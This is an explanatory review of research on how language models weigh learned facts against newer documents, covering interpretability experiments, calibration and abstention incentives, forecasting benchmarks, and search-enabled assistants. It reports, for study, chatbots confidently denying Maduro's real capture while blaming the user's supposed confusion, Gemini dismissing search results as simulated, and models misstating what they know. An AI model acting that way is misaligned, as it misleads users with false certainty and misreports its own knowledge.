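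Sometimes the right version of a law is an older one. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, 13 models answered using either the current statutes or those in force at the time of the case. When the relevant law had since been repealed, they agreed with the court in 58.4% of answers with the older text and 53.9% with the current one. When the law hadn't changed, the figures were almost equal, at 61.2% and 60.9%. Both texts were real law, so checking that a statute was authentic would not have prevented the extra errors made with the current text.

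### True official documents and outdated answers

Very few experiments give a model a true official document that corrects an outdated answer, although these are the most direct evidence of how it would treat a surprising official order. The study with the German tenant comes closest. It contains 312 questions on German statutes, some of which depend on amendments made after the models' training data ended. Prior and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on these. Accuracy was very poor without documents but improved substantially when software supplied the version of the statute in force on the date of the case. Ordinary web search improved accuracy less consistently. On separate questions about older cases, it also tended to lead models to newer law that didn't apply.

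In the successful setups, the software extracted the date from the question and filtered out other versions of the law, so the model only had to use the text it received. That text came from a privately run website with unofficial copies, because Germany has no authoritative machine-readable database of past statutes. An official source therefore can't explain the improvement. To measure the effect of authority, researchers would have to present the same true amendment both as an official text and as, say, an anonymous post. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) also uses true evidence about events too recent for some models to know about, such as Chelsea winning the 2025 Club World Cup. But its evidence for that event reads like an encyclopedia entry, not a primary source.

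Medical guidelines provide a larger set of real official changes. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 revised recommendations and gave models each old recommendation with evidence from the new guideline. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of 14 models, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but fully incorporated the revision in only 77.9%.

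Most of these failures probably didn't come from the model rejecting the new guideline. Qwen3-4B, the small model that Zeng and colleagues examined most closely, did not fully incorporate the new guideline in 41.5% of cases, but it kept outdated content in only 5.9%. Common errors included leaving out an important condition or misstating which patients the advice covered. When one recommendation entirely replaced another, the model recognised the change 94.5% of the time but fully incorporated it only 41.1%. The prompt also contained the old recommendation, so any outdated content could have come from there rather than from the model's memory.

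## How the conflict is settled inside the network

The experiments described so far recorded only what models wrote. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also record the numbers it computes while producing an answer, change some of them and check whether the answer changes. Most of this work uses small models and very short contradictions, such as the sentence "The capital of Poland is London" followed by a question about Poland's capital.

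### How two candidate answers get their scores

A language model runs text through a stack of layers. For each token it holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer updates the list by adding to it:

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here x is the list after layer l, a is what the layer's attention heads add, and m is what its feed-forward block adds. An attention head brings in information from earlier tokens, so it can copy "London" from the document to the position where the answer will begin. A feed-forward block works on one position at a time. Researchers often think these blocks store facts and attention heads help retrieve them, but this is not settled. Augenstein reports that her group could remove most neurons from the feed-forward layers they studied without significantly changing the predictions.

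After the last layer, the network turns the list at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Apart from a rescaling step, each score is the sum of what the separate components contributed. The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$\frac{P(\text{London})}{P(\text{Warsaw})} = e^{\,s_{\text{London}} - s_{\text{Warsaw}}}$$

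The following scores are invented:

| Component | Warsaw | London |
|---|---|---|
| Head that recalls the learned capital | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Head that copies from the document | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Everything else | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Total | 11.5 | 11.9 |

London leads by 0.4, so the model answers London in 60% of the cases where it gives one of the two. If the copying head's output were a fifth weaker, it would add 0.4 to Warsaw and 3.12 to London. The totals would then be 11.4 for Warsaw and 11.12 for London, and Warsaw would lead with 57%, although the stored fact about Poland is unchanged. In a real network, changing one head also changes the input to all later layers, so researchers have to rerun the model to see the full effect.

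### Patching and steering

In activation patching, researchers run the network on two prompts that differ in one respect. Both might contain the false sentence about Poland, but the first adds "Ignore the context" and the second adds "Only listen to the context". The researchers copy part of the network's internal state from the first run over the matching part in the second. If the answer switches from London to Warsaw, the copied part was enough to determine the choice. Repeating this for each layer shows where the difference between the prompts takes effect.

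In steering, researchers push the internal state along a fixed direction, which is a pattern of increases and decreases across the list of numbers. They often find the direction by averaging the difference between two kinds of run, and then add a multiple of it:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Here h is the list at one layer, d is the direction and α is the strength of the push. Almost any strong push changes the scores a little, so if two answers have nearly equal scores, a push in a random direction will sometimes reverse their order. A fair test therefore compares the effect of d with the effects of random directions of the same length.

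### Heads that recall and heads that copy

The first studies looked for individual attention heads that favour either the learned fact or the prompt. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired 248 countries with wrong capitals to make 62,992 prompts for the Pythia and GPT-2 models. Pythia's training data is public, so they could count how often each name occurs in it. The models gave the learned capital more often when the country was common in the data. The models also gave the wrong city from the prompt less often when that city, such as Beijing, was common in the data.

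Yu and colleagues calculated how much each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia 1.4B added to the scores of the learned capital and the city given in the prompt, and picked out one head that consistently favoured the learned capital. When they multiplied its output by −0.7, which reversed its effect, the share of answers taken from the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, and the share of learned answers fell from 43% to 4%. Moving the model towards its learned answers was much harder, and strengthening the same head raised their share only to 50%.

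The head promoted geographical words in general. On CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many fields, the same change reduced answers from both memory and context and produced more invalid ones, so the head was not a general switch between the two.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, tested which attention heads favoured learned answers and which favoured answers from the context in eight models, the largest of them Llama 2 13B. They then set the output of groups of these heads to zero. On questions about capitals, removing heads that favoured the context raised the average share of learned answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing heads that favoured learned answers raised the share of answers from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing heads selected using capitals also changed answers about official languages, where the share of learned answers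 for GPT-2 XL rose from 42.2% to 74.4%. The researchers didn't measure how removing heads affected the models' other abilities.

When the prompt contained both a true and a false sentence about the same capital, GPT-2 XL gave the learned answer 97.6% of the time. Blocking connections between tokens suggested that it copied the answer from the true sentence instead of recalling it. This may help explain why GPT-4 kept its learned answers so much more often when one of the passages supported them, since the network can copy the answer from that passage as well as recall it.

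A head can also favour the learned answer by lowering the score of the answer in the prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In GPT-2 small, the two heads that most favoured "Apple" took their information from the word "Google" and lowered its score, but did little to raise the score of "Apple". When the researchers multiplied the attention these heads gave to "Google" by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia 6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

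Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* that these results depended heavily on the model and the prompt. They reproduced the main results on both original models, but on Llama 3.1 8B the attention heads were far less specialised, and changing the most influential ones raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The method for measuring a head's contribution may also work less well in that model.

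In GPT-2 small, rewording the prompt raised the share of true answers as much as changing the heads did. When Dotsinski and colleagues asked "What company developed iPhone?" instead of having the model finish a sentence it had just seen, the share rose from 5% to about 50%. More than half of the original prompts were about cars or electronics, and many product names, such as "Honda Aviator", contain the answer. On most other subjects, the model still usually gave the false answer after its heads were changed.

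### A direction that controls reliance on context

Later work looked for a pattern in the residual stream that affects whether a model relies on the context or on what it learned, whatever the subject. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions to use or ignore a false passage. On 95% of questions, the trained model both gave the passage's answer when told to use the passage and gave the learned answer when told to ignore it.

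Patching the attention output in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. When patching switched the model towards the context, however, the context's answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. The middle layers therefore seem to determine which source the model uses, and later layers seem to retrieve the answer from it.

The researchers then trained a single direction u at layer 16 and removed the instruction from the prompt. Instead of adding a push, they replaced the state's existing value along u with a fixed number c:

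$$\tilde{h} = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

With c set to 6, the model should follow the passage, and with c set to −6, it should ignore it. Setting c this way gave 83% accuracy on the same two-way test, 12 points less than the written instruction gave. The same direction gave 73% on the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama, which had no training on this task and did much worse when the researchers told it which source to use. On the base model, it scored 0% without examples but worked very well with ten examples in the prompt. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

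The effect was strongest when the model could copy its answer from the passage. The model was less reliable when it had to use the new information in a further step, such as working out (5 + 1)/2 after the passage redefines 5 + 1 as 8. Many real corrections require such a step. In the German tenancy case, the new statute doesn't contain the answer to the tenant's question, so the model has to apply it to the dates and the email.

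Newer evidence suggests that such a direction isn't limited to planted facts. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) learned one from simple factual conflicts and applied it to retrieved documents, memory tasks and rule-following. It consistently increased the use of information from the prompt in four model families. They interpret it as a general preference for external information. It is therefore useful when the document is right, but it doesn't help a model distinguish correct documents from incorrect ones.

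### Older answers over newer ones that the model also knows

A conflict can arise even without a document if the model's weights contain both an old fact and its replacement, as RedPajama's may. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that give an outdated answer also hold the newer one.

They collected 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They tested four base models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each change, they compared the average log probability per token of the old and new names. A case counted as a conflict if it met three conditions:

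- The model gave the old name a higher probability when asked who holds the office.
- It gave the new name a higher probability when the question began with a date in the new person's term.
- With that date, the new name's average log probability was at least −3, or roughly a 5% chance per token.

Each of the four models ranked the old name first in 53–54% of the 8,746 changes, but few of these cases were conflicts in this sense. Llama had the most conflicts, 596, about one in eight of its outdated preferences. In the remaining cases, the model may not have learned the newer name, or a date may not have been enough to elicit it.

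The table shows how often each intervention put the new name ahead of the old one in the conflict cases.

| Model | Conflicts | Date prefix | Instruction to be current | Patching one layer | Learned direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 101 | 61.4% | 41.6% | 72.3% | 51.5% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 248 | 78.2% | 27.8% | 85.1% | 61.7% | 17.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 481 | 79.4% | 15.4% | 82.4% | 29.3% | 24.1% |
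| Llama 3.1 8B | 596 | 80.5% | 19.3% | 81.6% | 38.2% | 31.2% |

The date prefix put a phrase such as "In 2021:" before the ordinary question. Its success rate is high partly because the researchers chose cases in which a date had already led the model to give the newer name. More surprisingly, a slightly different way of giving the date failed in 19–39% of cases. Asking for the most up-to-date fact worked much less well, perhaps because base models are not trained to follow instructions.

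For patching, Hossain and colleagues took the state at the last token of the dated question and put it into the run without a date. This worked best in the upper layers. In Llama, the best layer was the last one, where a high rate isn't surprising because the state almost completely determines the next token. In every model, several neighbouring layers did nearly as well as the best one. This result is more informative because it points to a region of the network rather than a single layer.

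The learned direction was the average change that a date made to the state. It clearly beat a random direction in both Qwen models, but by only seven percentage points in Llama and five in Mistral. Pushing the state in a random direction reversed 18–31% of the answers, so the models' preferences for many of those answers must have been weak. The comparison also slightly favours the learned direction, because the researchers built it using some of the same cases. On offices they had kept out of training, it corrected 32–54% of cases, though there were only 32 to 87 per model. It also changed 15–21% of answers that didn't need correcting.

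The direction worked at least as well when the researchers applied it at layer 2 or 3, where patching had almost no effect. Applying it can therefore change the answer at layers other than the one where a date takes effect, which weakens any claim that the preference is stored at one point in the network.

All these figures depend on knowing in advance which questions involve a conflict. A detector trained to find them from the model's internal state had an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the push was applied only where the detector flagged a conflict, recovery fell to 3–8%. When the models wrote freely, no intervention consistently produced the newer name. Base models often continued with a definition or other text that named nobody.

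The older name may have an advantage because it appeared in more training text, but Hossain and colleagues didn't test this directly. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021, which left little time for coverage of the new office-holder to accumulate. The changes that caused conflicts also varied by model. Of the 1,287 that caused a conflict in at least one model, only six did so in all four.

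### From one sentence to a news report

These experiments show that researchers can find where a preference takes effect in small open models and can often shift it. It is much less certain that all conflicts share one mechanism. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which attention heads switched between favouring the context and favouring memory after a slight change in the conflict, and in which the combined effect of several interventions differed from the sum of their separate effects. For conflicts between two stored facts, *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports that changing selected heads worked better than changing whole layers, and that the conflict appeared in the last layers. The direction that Minder and colleagues found at layer 16 selects between a passage and memory, so it isn't clear that it could also select between two memories.

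A news report also differs from a sentence about Warsaw because it spreads its claim over hundreds of tokens, along with a date, a publisher and details that make it more or less believable. Most of these experiments examined the model's internal state just before the first word of its answer. A current reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering, and an early remark, such as Gemini 3 Pro's comment that its search results were probably simulated, can influence the rest. The outcome may therefore not depend on a single choice at a single position. Outsiders can't test this in Gemini by patching or steering it, because Google doesn't release its weights.

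## Whether models express the right uncertainty about later events

A model that lacks a fact can still give a useful answer if it makes its uncertainty clear. The right way to do this depends on the question:

- For a new fact, such as the winner of a later World Cup, the model should say "I do not know".
- For a fact that may have changed, such as which iPhone is the newest, it should give the answer it learned and add that this may have changed since its training.
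- For something nobody knows yet, such as whether a government will survive next month's vote, it should give a probability.

ChatGPT denied that Nicolás Maduro had been captured, but its training data didn't cover that period. Missing reports are evidence against an event only if the data would probably have contained them had the event happened. Suppose a model's data covers the week of an alleged raid, and a real raid would go unreported only one time in a hundred. Finding no reports then divides the odds that the raid happened by 100. If the data ended before that week, reports would be missing whether or not the raid took place, so the odds don't change. The model can then say that it has no information about a raid, but it has no grounds for denying that one happened.

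A warning that a fact may have changed can also include the probability that it is still true. Suppose 15% of chief executives leave their jobs each year (an invented figure). The probability that someone who held the job at the training cutoff still holds it 18 months later is 0.85^1.5, or about 78%. A model could therefore give that person's name with 78% confidence, but its confidence in the person's birthplace shouldn't fall with time. The model needs today's date to calculate this, and it can only get the date from the context.

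### Why training rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that errors begin in pre-training and survive because tests reward guessing. To write only true statements, a model must in effect be able to tell true statements from false ones. For a model that has had only pre-training, they prove this lower bound on its errors:

$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

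Here err is the share of the model's generated statements that are false, and err_iiv is the share of mistakes it would make if researchers used its probabilities to sort an equal mix of valid and false statements. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to false statements among plausible ones, and δ measures miscalibration. For a birthday, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so the ratio is 1/364, and δ is usually small after pre-training. If nothing in the training data points to the right date, the sorting is no better than chance, so err_iiv is close to one half and nearly every date the model generates will be wrong.

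Facts that appear only once in the data cause a similar problem. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the theory predicts that such a model will give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. Many facts about events shortly before a cutoff probably appear only once, and events after it don't appear at all. The theorem assumes that users' questions resemble those in the training data, and Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when the questions differ.

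Post-training could teach a model to abstain in these cases. However, most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing therefore never does worse, even when p is 1%. The proposed remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each error and to state this rule in the question. The average score for answering is then:

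$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. Picking at random from four options earns an average of 0.25 points per question under ordinary scoring but loses 2 points under this rule.

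Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might still score that response below a fair answer containing errors. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt the penalty for wrong answers, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence while the main benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

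The argument explains why models guess, but not why they differ so much. In LLMLagBench, some models refused 13% of questions about later events and others refused 99%, so some developers evidently taught abstention even though the usual benchmarks don't reward it. The argument also doesn't explain why models deny that later events happened, since a false denial generally scores no better than "I don't know".

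A penalty also works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 95% sure last year's iPhone is the latest will still answer when t is 0.9. Training with the penalty would correct this only if the questions included facts that had changed since the model learned them.

### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Researchers have found part of the mechanism that determines whether a model declines to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The researchers split its internal activity into features, which are patterns that respond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or weaken others.

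Researchers found a "can't answer" circuit in a language model that is active by default and leads the model to respond that it has too little information. When a question is about someone the model has learned a lot about, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities inhibit this circuit and the model answers. When the question was about an unknown name, "Michael Batkin", the circuit stayed active and the model declined to answer. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model consistently answered that Batkin played chess.

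The same error can happen without any intervention if the model recognises a name but has learned little else about the person. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image classification that he didn't write. The researchers think his familiar name partly suppressed the refusal, and the model then produced a plausible title.

A familiar name in a question about a new event could also switch off the refusal. If a user asks which job a famous politician accepted last week, the model might give an old job or invent a new one, even though its weights contain nothing about last week. Anthropic didn't test questions about later events, so this is only a prediction. Other cues, such as a recent date in the question, may restore the refusal. That would help explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash refused nearly every question about later events, even though many of them probably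 included well-known names.

*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* gives similar evidence from an open model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. It follows up work by Ferrando and colleagues, who found features for known entities in the model and showed that changing them affected its behaviour. In the follow-up, the model wrongly placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when the prompt was in Arabic, but steering with the entity features still worked. The mechanism therefore seems to depend much more on whether the model recognises the name than on whether the fact it has learned is right. Such a mechanism could easily miss an outdated fact, because the model recognises the company or person and has learned an answer.

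Both models are small and old by current standards, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. The researchers also had to raise some features far above their normal levels to change the answer.

### What models claim to know and what they can answer

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's claims about its knowledge match its answers. Its benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026, including monthly figures such as inflation and exchange rates, month-end share prices for 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Investors often test a model by having it "predict" past prices, but this doesn't measure forecasting ability if the model learned those prices in training.

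For each fact, the researchers asked four separate questions, without search:

1. The value question asks, for example, what inflation was in June 2023 and offers 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%.
2. The recall question offers each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess.
3. The prediction question asks the model to predict the value, and to choose between already knowing the outcome and making a prediction.
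4. The dated prediction question adds an instruction to assume that today is 31 May 2023 and to answer as on that date.

A model can answer some of these questions correctly without having learned the facts. Choosing the option closest to the previous month's value gives the right answer for 47% of the numerical facts, so the researchers excluded those when they measured accuracy. The Federal Reserve kept rates unchanged in 78% of months, so the researchers gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight. These controls left 1,340 facts, on which guessing scores about 27%.

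| Model | Correct on the value question | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it says it doesn't know | Claims to know on the prediction question: no date → past date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% | 39% → 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% | 37% → 46% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% | 33% → 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% | 63% → 0% |
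| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% | 63% → 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% | 68% → 45% |

GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly, but the published breakdown implies that it claimed to know only about 45% of them. The overall figure for claimed knowledge is lower, at 38%, because it includes facts that the researchers left out of the accuracy figure.

On controlled facts that the model said it didn't know, its accuracy dropped from 75% through the third quarter of 2024 to 33% afterwards. If it scores 33% without any relevant knowledge, then it had useful information on about 63% of the earlier facts it said it didn't know, since (0.75 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) is about 0.63.

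The gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge was largest for share prices, where GPT-5 chose the right value 59% of the time and claimed to know it 5% of the time. These disclaimers may still have been right. Someone who couldn't recall that Intel closed at $55.51 in January 2021 might still pick that price out of four, and would be right not to claim to know it. A probability would describe such partial knowledge better than either of the available statements. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that models may behave differently when they can express their confidence freely.

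GPT-5 correctly responded that it didn't know for nearly all of the 231 controlled facts from after the point where its accuracy dropped. Its low rate of claimed knowledge is therefore mainly a problem for people who test forecasts on past data, and much less of one for people who ask about recent events.

Llama 3.3 70B made the opposite error. Its accuracy fell to about chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it claimed to know the economic figures for seven more quarters, until the first quarter of 2023. Pęzik and colleagues found that its accuracy on news events first dropped in February 2023. Its claims may therefore reflect its general knowledge of a period rather than whether it learned these figures. For the other three large models, the drop in accuracy and the end of the claims were at most one quarter apart, although GPT-4o's gap widened to six quarters when the researchers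 changed the threshold for the end of knowledge. The two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts but scored only about ten points above chance.

Telling models to answer as of a past date changed how often most of them claimed to know the answer, but had little effect on their accuracy. GPT-5's claims of knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Accuracy also changed by at most one point in the other three large models, though DeepSeek claimed knowledge more often after the instruction. When told to predict Intel's January 2021 price as of 31 December 2020, GPT-5 said that it didn't know the outcome and chose $55.51. That claim was arguably correct, because the prompt told it to answer as of that date, but its prediction evidently still depended on what it had learned about later prices.

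A model's claims about its own knowledge can depend heavily on the date in its context, as with GPT-4o's denial of the meeting between Biden and Xi.

### The Brier score

If an event hasn't happened yet, every model can truthfully say that it doesn't know the outcome. A probability is more informative, and researchers usually score probabilities with the Brier score:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

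Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives 80% to a bill passing, 30% to a minister resigning and 60% to a strike, and only the bill passes. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, so the score is 0.49/3, or about 0.16. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, whatever happens.

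Unlike right-or-wrong scoring, the Brier score rewards a model for stating the probability it actually estimates. If the model's estimate for an event is p but it states q, its expected score under that estimate is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when q equals p.

Paleka and colleagues point out that a competition can still reward gambling. Suppose ten questions all depend on one evenly balanced election. A forecaster who answers 50% on each will score 0.25 (lower is better). One who picks a winner and answers every question with certainty will score either 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5. This strategy is much worse on average, but it has an even chance of coming first.

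### How answers leak into tests of forecasting

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often use backtests, in which a model forecasts events whose outcomes are already known. FinDendro shows how outcomes the model has already learned can spoil such a test. The questions themselves can also give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has a definite answer in 2025, that answer must be no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues (2024), and at least 10% in another dataset, had resolved early in a similar way.

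Search can leak later information even when researchers restrict it by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "Nihon Hidankyo", the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to the months before the October announcement. One result dated January 2024 still mentioned the prize. A search for "wuhan" limited to results from before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Its pages may have dated from before the cutoff, but later updates to the search engine probably raised their ranking.

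Human forecasts can leak too, because many test questions come from websites where people had been publishing their own probabilities for months. If a model's probabilities match theirs, it may have copied them.

Small differences in processing can also change which forecaster does better when two scores are close. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a backtest in which a language model scored 0.0934 and a human crowd scored 0.0952, where lower is better. Only the model's probabilities had been statistically adjusted. Without that adjustment, the model scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd's score.

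Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, measured how much outcomes learned in training can distort a comparison between models. He asked 15 models, none of which could search the web, for probabilities on questions from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. Ten of the models were commercial cloud systems, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and five were small models that he ran locally.

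On the original 208 questions, the cloud models' average forecast scored 0.254 and the local models' scored 0.345, which is 35.8% worse. Many of these questions had resolved before the training cutoffs of some cloud models. Douven then used 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, 46 of them newly collected. The cloud models' score worsened to 0.312 while the local models' barely changed, at 0.340, so the gap shrank to 8.9%. The gap was 13.4% on the 48 later questions from the original set, so the new questions can't account for most of the change.

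The individual models show a similar effect. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 77.8% of the questions that resolved before its cutoff and 51.4% of the later ones, but there were only 27 earlier questions.

Both groups scored worse on the clean questions than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%, so the smaller gap doesn't show that small models forecast nearly as well as large ones. Without news, neither group had much useful information, and overconfidence made their forecasts worse. When Douven trained a logistic regression to combine the models' answers, the score was 0.241, only slightly better than 0.25.

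Later news can't explain all of the difference between models and people. Douven compared each model with Manifold's betting price on the date of that model's cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.273 and the market 0.132, where lower is better, and models scored about twice the market's figure on average. But he told the models to think only briefly and limited their response length, so a system with more time might have done better.

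### Live forecasting results in 2026

In a live test, models forecast before anyone knows the outcomes, which removes most of these leaks. The Forecasting Research Institute's live benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. In July 2026, the institute announced that the best AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), parity here means that the difference was no longer statistically detectable.

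Lightning Rod, a company that builds AI forecasters, describes one week of a forecasting benchmark's leaderboard in *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. The median superforecaster still ranked first, with a Brier index of 69.3, but several AI systems were within the superforecasters' confidence interval. The human panel was last surveyed in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a fair adjustment for the difficulty of the two sets. A small human advantage could still exist.

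AI systems have also improved quickly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition on the forecasting website Metaculus. In June 2025, the best bot came 25th, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). That September, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth out of 549 entrants.

Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models and projected that the models might pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth.

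A single win is weaker evidence than this steady rise in rank, since luck and gambling on related questions can decide first place. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose writer works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that AI forecasters are now nearly as good as skilled human forecasters but calls recent tournament successes "exhibition results". Trading profits are even harder to interpret. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but the most successful of many traders will always include some who were lucky.

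### What good forecasts show about handling new events

The winning systems draw on outside research as well as what the model learned in training. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes them as ordinary frontier models inside a program that guides them through a long research process. When the blog's author asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, it read 16 websites within two minutes and gave a probability of 7% after five minutes. For a question in the Metaculus Cup, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

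These systems therefore have to accept and use reports from after their training cutoff. A system that regularly dismissed such reports as fiction, as some versions of Gemini did in their reasoning, would have trouble winning a competition about current events. The results are good evidence that language models don't have to disbelieve recent news. Douven's results suggest that the same models wouldn't have accurate confidence without documents, and the competition results don't show otherwise.

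Forecasting questions also remove some of the difficulty of real surprises, because someone has already thought of the event, stated precisely what would count, and set a deadline. The model can infer from the question that the event is a realistic possibility. Users often ask about events that nobody thought to put in a forecasting question. Newer systems can write their own questions about the future, according to Mantic's cofounder in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, but the competitions score answers to questions the organisers set.

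Skill at ordinary forecasts does not necessarily carry over to other kinds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the institute thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the best human forecasters. A model faces a similar problem after a surprising event, when it has to work out what else has probably changed.

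Average Brier scores also barely reflect whether a model gives rare events enough probability. Suppose one model gives a rare event a probability of 1% and another gives it 0.1%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.980 and 0.998. That difference would be less than 0.0001 when averaged over the 297 questions Metaculus scored in its spring 2026 bot tournament.

The same difference matters a great deal when a report of the event arrives. In the earlier Bayes example, starting at 1% instead of 0.1% raised the final probability from 16% to 66%. Two models with almost identical forecasting scores could therefore treat the same report differently, one as probably true and the other as probably false.

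## How assistants with web search handle breaking news

A surprising report can change a model's answer only if the report is in the model's context. The forecasting systems that did well in 2026 read many web pages before giving a probability, but an ordinary chatbot may answer a question about this morning's news without reading any.

### Five steps from question to answer

An assistant with web search has to get through five steps, and each can go wrong:

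1. It decides whether to search. As CJR explains, live search is slow and uses a lot of computing, so companies rely on automated routing to pick out the questions that seem to need it. If the routing is wrong, the model answers from its weights alone.
2. It writes a query. A query in the wrong language, or with the wrong name in it, can miss every useful page.
3. It retrieves pages. The right page may be too new for the search index, or its publisher may block the company's crawler.
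4. It judges the results. The model can believe a false page or dismiss a true one, as Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning did when it treated search results as simulated.
5. It writes the answer. The model can attach a correct figure to the wrong person, or fill a gap in the pages with a guess.

If an assistant confidently denies that a news event happened and doesn't list its sources, the user can't tell whether it never searched or searched and rejected the results.

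### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

United States forces captured Maduro early on Saturday 3 January 2026. An Associated Press report by Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) was online by 8:35 a.m. Eastern time. Hours after the raid, WIRED asked several chatbots about it, and CJR quotes two of the replies. ChatGPT's reply began "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, replied that credible reporting didn't support the premise of the question and that Maduro was still president as of late 2025.

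Both replies also gave explanations for the user's supposed mistake. Perplexity's cited misinformation or hypothetical scenarios, and ChatGPT's cited sensational headlines, social media and confusion between sanctions and military action. Marcus, who describes the case in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, sees it as a sign that language models are unreliable in the face of novelty. He adds that Claude and Google's assistant didn't make the error, so a search that day could evidently find the news.

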